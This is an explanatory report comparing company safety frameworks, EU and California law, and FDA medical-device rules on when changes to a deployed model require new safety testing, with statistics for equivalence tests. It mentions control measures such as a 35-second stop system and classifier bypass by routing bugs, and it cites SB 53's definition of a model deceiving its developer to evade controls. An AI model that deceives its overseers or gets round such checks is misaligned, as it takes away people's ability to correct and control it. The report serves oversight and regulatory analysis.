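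Safeguards can also change more often than the model does. Under plans Anthropic published in 2024, engineers would regularly update the classifiers with newly discovered attacks. If they could not immediately fix a weakness, they could adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules. This change is meant to make the service safer, but it also creates a configuration that nobody tested before release.

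Under OpenAI's pre-release rules, one model can pass through several configurations. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on a document OpenAI published that November, describes three stages: research, internal use and public release. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. It configures its classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons the same way for employees as for the public.

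Research setups can be much larger than the public product. OpenAI, for example, says it combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. A test of one agent would be weak evidence of how such a group would behave, even if the weights were identical.

During research, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds through a central system called Control Room. The stop happens in the inference infrastructure, so it works even if researchers have not added a stop function to their own programs. A fault in this infrastructure could disable the stop without changing the results of a test of the weights.

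### When developers test again

The *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI lists four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- agents that substantially extend what AI can do
- smaller updates or *distilled* models (models trained to imitate another) with unexpectedly large gains in capability
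- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply

The last example means that OpenAI may have to reassess a model whose weights have not changed. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, and many changes to a serving stack would be ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so these rules may change.

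Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, it must separately analyze the risks of any newly released model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

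An earlier version, in effect from October 2024, had a numerical trigger. It required Anthropic to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of training computation with improvements in efficiency, or after six months of improvements made after training. A change in the serving stack would not have increased effective compute. The current trigger is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

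Reporting on a fixed schedule draws attention to gradual changes even if nobody regards them as a new model, but the delay can be long. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may appear six months later. A change made just after the first report's coverage date could go undescribed for about seven months.

Anthropic has to commission outside review of these judgments in only two cases. The first is when a report leaves out important information and covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review.

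### Models, systems and modifications in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A *general-purpose AI model* displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different applications. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the Act's introductory text, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

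A chatbot's weights clearly belong to the model and its interface to the system, but the definitions don't settle whether a number format, a sampling routine or a limit on reasoning is part of the model.

A *substantial modification* is a change to a system, after release, that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. If the maker of a hospital product had planned and assessed a switch to 4-bit weights in advance, the switch would not be a substantial modification. An unplanned switch would be one if it affected compliance.

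Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Converting weights to 4 bits uses a tiny fraction of that. If the original provider develops its own model further after the main training run, the guidelines count the results as part of the same model's lifecycle, so one "model" in EU law can include several sets of weights.

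California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, also uses training to define which models it covers. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The Act does not define "substantially modified".

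OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company applies the EU and California rules. OpenAI has signed an EU Code of Practice that requires a *Model Report* on each covered model, and it uses that document as its transparency report in California.

Under the Code, OpenAI updates the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. The Code's examples also include an increase in *inference compute*, the computation a model uses to answer.

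Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments, it may run what it calls light-touch evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

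### Three changes under four sets of rules

Suppose a company makes three changes to a frontier model that it has already assessed. It doubles the maximum number of reasoning tokens, replaces the 16-bit weights with a 4-bit copy, and accidentally routes some requests around a safety classifier. The table applies each set of rules to all three changes. Several entries are interpretations, because none of the texts discusses these exact cases.

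| | Doubled reasoning budget | 4-bit weights | Routing bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | New assessment if the model could plausibly reach a new threshold | Ordinarily nothing if the original is below "High"; otherwise unclear | Review of the safeguards |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear whether this counts as a more capable model; otherwise next Risk Report | Next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, if noteworthy |
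| EU Code of Practice | Updated Model Report if the change materially undermines the risk case | Probably nothing if the copy is similarly safe | Incident report only if serious harm follows |
| SB 53 | Unclear, probably nothing | Unclear, probably nothing | Incident report only if it meets the narrow definition |

#### A doubled reasoning budget

The result under OpenAI's policy depends on whether the new reasoning budget is within the range already tested. A customer who switches from medium to max effort stays within that range if OpenAI tested the model at max. But if OpenAI raises the maximum, no earlier test covers the new setting, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to judge whether the extra reasoning could take the model over a threshold.

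It can't make that judgment from the size of the budget alone, because in ARC Prize's tests more effort helped Astra a lot with one harness and hardly at all with the other. Rerunning the automated capability tests at the new limit would be a fairly cheap way to find out, and OpenAI's light-touch evaluations would allow this.

Under Anthropic's policy, releasing a more capable "model" triggers an early analysis, but the policy does not specify whether the same weights with a larger reasoning budget qualify. SB 53 is similarly unclear. Extra reasoning does not add to the computation used in training, but a large enough gain in ability might make the result a substantially modified version.

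#### A move to 4-bit weights

In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that quantizing a model below the "High" threshold will ordinarily require no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the model's capabilities have increased significantly. This is reasonable for capabilities, because rounding the weights rarely makes a model more capable.

The exception does not cover OpenAI's flagship, Astra, which reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI would have to apply the general rule to a 4-bit version of Astra and consider whether the existing reports still apply to it.

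The Capabilities Report would probably still hold for a 4-bit copy of the model, but the Safeguards Report might not. In Kaya's experiments, the 4-bit version of one small model continued harmful replies more often than the original did. If a company's safety case relies on refusals, a 4-bit copy could pass every capability test and still be less safe. A developer should repeat the refusal tests after quantizing a model, even when it has no reason to repeat the capability tests.

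Lower costs can also move a model across a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which the company defines as "within a factor of 5". A model that could do the work at eight times the cost of the staff would not meet this condition. A 4-bit version that did the same work at half the original model's cost would meet it, because it would cost only four times as much as the staff.

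The rules have less effect when another company quantizes an open-weight model. The original developer may have no control over the copy, and the company that quantized it will almost never reach the Commission's threshold of one third of the original training compute. A customer could therefore use a 4-bit model whose refusals nobody was required to test.

#### A routing bug

A bug that only makes answers worse, as the 2025 Claude misrouting appeared to do, would probably create no duty under any of the four sets of rules. In SB 53, a *critical safety incident* covers events such as death or injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The AI Act also limits serious incidents to those with consequences such as death, major damage or a breach of fundamental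 rights.

A bug that bypasses a safety classifier is more serious, but the legal result may be the same if no harm follows. The companies' own policies are stricter. OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where possible and appropriate. Anthropic has to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, even temporary ones, but can generally wait until its next Risk Report.

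All these duties depend on someone noticing the fault. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press. Anthropic had user complaints in August 2025 and still needed weeks to find the cause, so a similar fault in a safety classifier could last a long time before any deadline began.

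## Whether to assess the weights, the serving stack or a range of configurations

Current laws and company policies often leave it unclear whether a change to a deployed model calls for new safety tests. This depends on what the original assessment was meant to cover. An assessor can examine the weights, the complete serving stack, or the weights within a declared range of configurations. Few people argue for following any one of these approaches strictly, but existing rules and testing practices lean toward one or another.

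### Assessing the weights

The best argument for assessing the weights is that they can leave the company's control. A thief who copies them, or anyone who downloads an openly released model, gets the model without the company's filters, system prompt or monitoring, and can choose any settings. Unlike a faulty router, which engineers can roll back within hours, weights that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled.

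The weights also limit what any configuration can do. A developer can therefore run one expensive test for each set of weights, using the strongest setup available, as OpenAI does in its capability tests. Laws that define frontier models by their training computation also focus on the weights.

A model can't run without a configuration, so a tester learns only what the weights can do in the configurations they tried. A weak harness can make a model look far less capable than it is, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

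Even an accurate upper limit on a model's capabilities is of little help if it is high. OpenAI already rates Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so another test of its weights would mostly confirm that the model is dangerous without safeguards. Its safety in public use depends on how reliably those safeguards work, and many of them are outside the weights.

### Assessing the serving stack

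Users reach a model's weights only through a serving stack, and filters, prompts and effort settings account for part of the product's safety. An assessment that leaves out such components doesn't describe the product people use. For example, xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts, and Claude Fable 5 relies on a classifier to pass risky requests to a weaker model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leans toward this position. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Many of these devices run on a *foundation model*, a general model that the device maker often buys from another company. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather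 than the foundation model. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports also examine a particular deployment.

The main objection to assessing the serving stack is that it changes too often for anyone to approve each version. OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags during its Codex investigation. If a regulator had taken a week to approve each removal in turn, the approvals would have taken more than a year. Approval could also delay repairs. When Anthropic rolled back its faulty sampling code in September 2025, the repaired service was technically a new version, and users would have kept getting bad replies until it was approved.

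Supporters can answer that assessment doesn't have to mean outside approval. A company could run automatic tests on every release and send only the risky changes to a reviewer, though it would then need a rule for deciding which changes are risky.

### Assessing a declared range

A declared range provides such a rule. The developer states the limits within which it has tested the weights, and tests again when a change goes beyond them. For example, a company might declare:

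- 16-bit or 8-bit weights
- temperatures from 0 to 1
- every effort level from low to max
- every batch size its servers can form
- a sampler that never drops the most probable token
- a safety classifier on every request
- system prompts that have passed a fixed set of tests

The strongest argument for assessing a range of configurations is that everyone knows what the assessment covers. The company can switch from high to medium effort without asking anyone, but has to run new tests before it serves a 4-bit copy. Moonshot AI does something similar on a small scale when it publishes reference scores for one temperature, top-p and output limit. The EU's AI Act treats planned changes to AI systems similarly.

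There may be too many combinations to test. Six effort levels, three temperatures, three cache formats, two weight formats and two harnesses make 216 configurations. Software testers often reduce such numbers with *pairwise testing*, which covers every pair of settings at least once and would need only 18 well-chosen configurations here. However, it can miss a fault that requires three conditions at once. Anthropic's approximate top-k bug depended on the batch size, the model configuration and the neighboring operations, and nobody would have thought to include the neighboring operations in a declaration.

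Testing only the ends of a range is also unsafe, because results don't always change steadily between them. Astra did worse at low effort than at either neighboring setting. The developer should therefore also test some points inside the range.

A company could also declare a very broad range of configurations and test only a few of them. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to check whether the tests support the declaration. The FDA already does this for some planned changes to medical devices.

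### How US law handles changes to medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, a notification in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before selling a modified version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. An improvement can also count as a significant effect.

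FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software. The manufacturer works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer documents it and probably needs no new submission.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, documentation is again probably enough.
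3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or different safeguard against serious harm? If so, the manufacturer probably has to submit.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance related to the intended use? If so, the manufacturer probably has to submit. If not, it documents the change.

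As of June 2026, the FDA still listed the 2017 version of its software guidance as final. The companion guidance for other kinds of changes, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), now has a note that it predates the current quality management rule. The software guidance came out on the same day, so its references to the older rule are also out of date.

Several details of the software guidance would suit language models. One is that the manufacturer compares each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, even if it has released many versions since. If ten updates each lower a model's success rate by half a percentage point, every update looks harmless compared with the previous version, but the total loss is 5 percentage points.

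A manufacturer must submit a change to the FDA if its risk analysis finds that the change could significantly affect safety, even if all routine tests succeed. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer should reconsider any decision not to submit. The FDA also warns that new compilers, software libraries and hardware platforms can unexpectedly alter how a device works, and Anthropic's top-k bug came from a compiler.

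In two of the FDA's examples, the same bug makes a laboratory analyzer merge new records with old ones. In the first, the programmers had made a mistake in the code, so the repair only brings the software back to its specification, and the manufacturer documents it. In the second, the written requirement was wrong, so the repair changes the design, and the manufacturer has to continue to the third question.

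Anthropic's move to exact top-k restored the specified behavior if its specification required the sampler to keep the most probable tokens, but it was a new design if the specification called for a fast approximation that occasionally dropped some of them.

In another example, the maker of a surgical robot wants fewer false alarms, so it increases the distance an instrument may move before a safety system stops it. The maker's own analysis finds the new distance safe, but the company must still submit a new 510(k) because the change loosens a safeguard against serious harm. By this standard, an AI company would need a new review to make a safety classifier less sensitive, even if its own tests found the change safe.

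### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that expects to update an AI device often can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. It replaced the FDA's edition of December 2024, which already named the three parts of a plan:

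- The *Description of Modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *Modification Protocol* explains how it will develop, test and introduce them.
- The *Impact Assessment* weighs their benefits and risks and describes how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them.

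Suppose a company sells a device that drafts treatment advice with a language model. Its plan might list a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. The protocol could require the new version to match the old one within a stated margin on 5,000 patient cases and to recommend no dangerous drug combinations. The impact assessment would weigh the benefit of faster replies against the risk of missed warnings. The company could introduce the 8-bit version if it passed, but the plan would not cover a version that failed or a switch to 4-bit weights.

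### Where the comparison fails

A medical device has an intended use, so its maker can define a correct result, but a general-purpose model has no such definition. One customer uses it to write code and another to discuss a divorce, and a change can help the first while harming the second. The problem exists even within medicine. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain how to write design requirements for generative AI, although those requirements should determine the criteria for passing a test.

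Device rules also depend on the manufacturer knowing when something has changed, and a company that builds on another company's model may not know. Covington reports that the FDA is asking which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates to such models. The agency has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models for device makers to cite with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing this information would not authorize the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

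A change control plan covers only planned changes, so it would not have included a fault that sent 16 percent of requests to the wrong servers. The FDA's second question makes such a fault easy to repair without a new submission, but does not help detect it. Lenz notes that current rules require new verification after a design change, while a device with generative AI may drift without a distinct change. The FDA's paper therefore suggests repeating benchmarks regularly, having clinicians review samples of the output, and monitoring for declining performance. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

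The FDA also has more power than the agencies that oversee general-purpose models. A manufacturer whose change requires a new 510(k) may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require an agency to clear each new version, so keeping such a model within a declared range would depend mostly on the developer's discipline.

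Even for medical devices, the rules for generative AI are far from settled. The FDA stresses that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), written by lawyers, argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

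### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A plan that allows a change if the new version "matches" the old one needs a test for matching. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it is designed to detect a difference, and a small sample may not provide enough evidence of one. Suppose the old version completes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one completes 74. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 5.6 percentage points to a loss of 17.6, so the new version could be much worse.

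*Equivalence testing* presumes that the two versions differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and accepts the versions as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of at least δ and one to rule out a gain of at least δ. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, this is the same as checking a 90 percent confidence interval.

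If both versions have the same true success rate p, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The value 1.645 comes from the 5 percent error rate. The value 1.282 gives an 80 percent chance of passing, because the remaining 20 percent is split between results that look too low and results that look too high. For a success rate of 80 percent:

| Margin (points) | Trials per version | Runs of a 500-task benchmark |
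|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,100 | 2 |
| 2 | about 6,900 | 14 |
| 1 | about 27,400 | 55 |
| 0.5 | about 109,600 | 219 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. A small real difference between the versions also makes the test harder to pass. If the new version is half a point worse and the margin is one point, the tester needs roughly 80,000 trials per version for the same chance of passing.

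Some changes can be verified with much less work. If engineers replace a kernel with one that is supposed to give identical results, they can check whether the logits match bit for bit. This check works only on a deterministic engine, which is a practical reason to accept such an engine's slower speed, at least on test servers.

### Who sets the margin

The developer has an incentive to choose a wide margin, because more of its changes will then pass. Anthropic considered the small loss from medium effort in Claude Code acceptable, but many users did not. Agreeing on a margin with customers beforehand would at least have revealed this disagreement.

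The tester should fix the margin before seeing results and base it on how much harm the difference could do. A margin of one point may be reasonable for a tool that summarizes meetings but far too wide for one that checks drug doses. Under a change control plan, the FDA can review the criteria in advance. For general-purpose models, an outside evaluator or a large customer could do the same review, but neither can usually force a developer to accept a narrower margin.

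A test with a narrow margin can still miss a serious fault. In the earlier example of misrouted requests, the average success rate fell by only 0.32 points. With a one-point margin and 27,400 trials per version, the faulty service would still pass about 62 percent of the time. The test would be working correctly, since the average changed by less than the margin.

An average can also hide an increase in dangerous replies if milder failures fall by the same number. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 harmful requests, 20 of which ask for help with a biological weapon. The old version refuses all 20 but complies with 200 of the milder requests. The new version complies with all 20 and with 180 of the milder ones. Both versions fail on exactly 2 percent of the requests.

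Testers should therefore set separate margins for different kinds of harm. They usually need to rule out only an increase in harmful replies, so a single one-sided test is enough. If the old version gives harmful replies to one request in 1,000, ruling out a doubling takes about 12,400 trials per version. If the rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 124,000.

For the worst harms, even the largest realistic sample may be too small. The FDA makes the related point that software failures are systematic, so ordinary statistics can't give their probability. If a manufacturer can't estimate how likely a harm is, the agency advises judging the risk by severity alone. For language models, this would mean using several independent safeguards against the worst replies, even if a test found no failures.

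### What each position would require

The table applies the three positions to six changes. The last column uses the example range declared above.

| Change | Weights | Serving stack | Declared range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Nothing | Tests under the new load | Nothing |
| Exact top-k | Nothing | Equivalence test for quality, plus refusal tests | Check on production chips that the sampler keeps the most probable token |
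| 4-bit weights | Refusal tests and a short capability check | The same tests on production servers | The same tests, because the format is outside the range |
| Medium effort as the new default | Nothing if earlier tests included the highest effort | Tests at medium effort in the actual product | Nothing |
| New system prompt | Nothing | Quality and safety tests with the new prompt | The fixed set of tests for prompts |
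| New fallback model | Assessment of the second model | Tests of both models, the classifier and the handover | The same as for the serving stack, because the second model is outside the range |

The positions differ least on 4-bit weights, because the stored numbers change and all three therefore require new refusal tests.

The serving-stack position can't be followed strictly for batch size, which can change after every generated token. Its supporters would have to test at several loads and treat the loads in between as covered, which already means declaring a range of configurations. The tests should include very heavy traffic, since the GLM-5 errors appeared only under load.

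A change can stay within the declared range and still matter to users. When Claude Code's default effort level changed to medium, a safety assessor who had tested every level would not have needed to run new tests, but customers got worse answers. A developer should therefore announce such a change and measure its effect on quality, even if the safety assessment remains valid.

A developer can't list every system prompt it may write, so it has to declare a test procedure instead, much like the protocol in a change control plan. The tests also have to use the model's complete input, which in Grok's case included more than the published prompt.

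A model's existing safety report is not enough to assess it as a fallback, because a failure rate that was acceptable in its old role may be too high in the new one. The public sends mostly harmless requests, but a fallback model gets the ones a classifier has flagged. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 20 flagged requests are dangerous. If the model gives harmful help with 2 percent of dangerous requests in both roles, it produces 20 harmful replies per million ordinary requests and 1,000 per million flagged requests.
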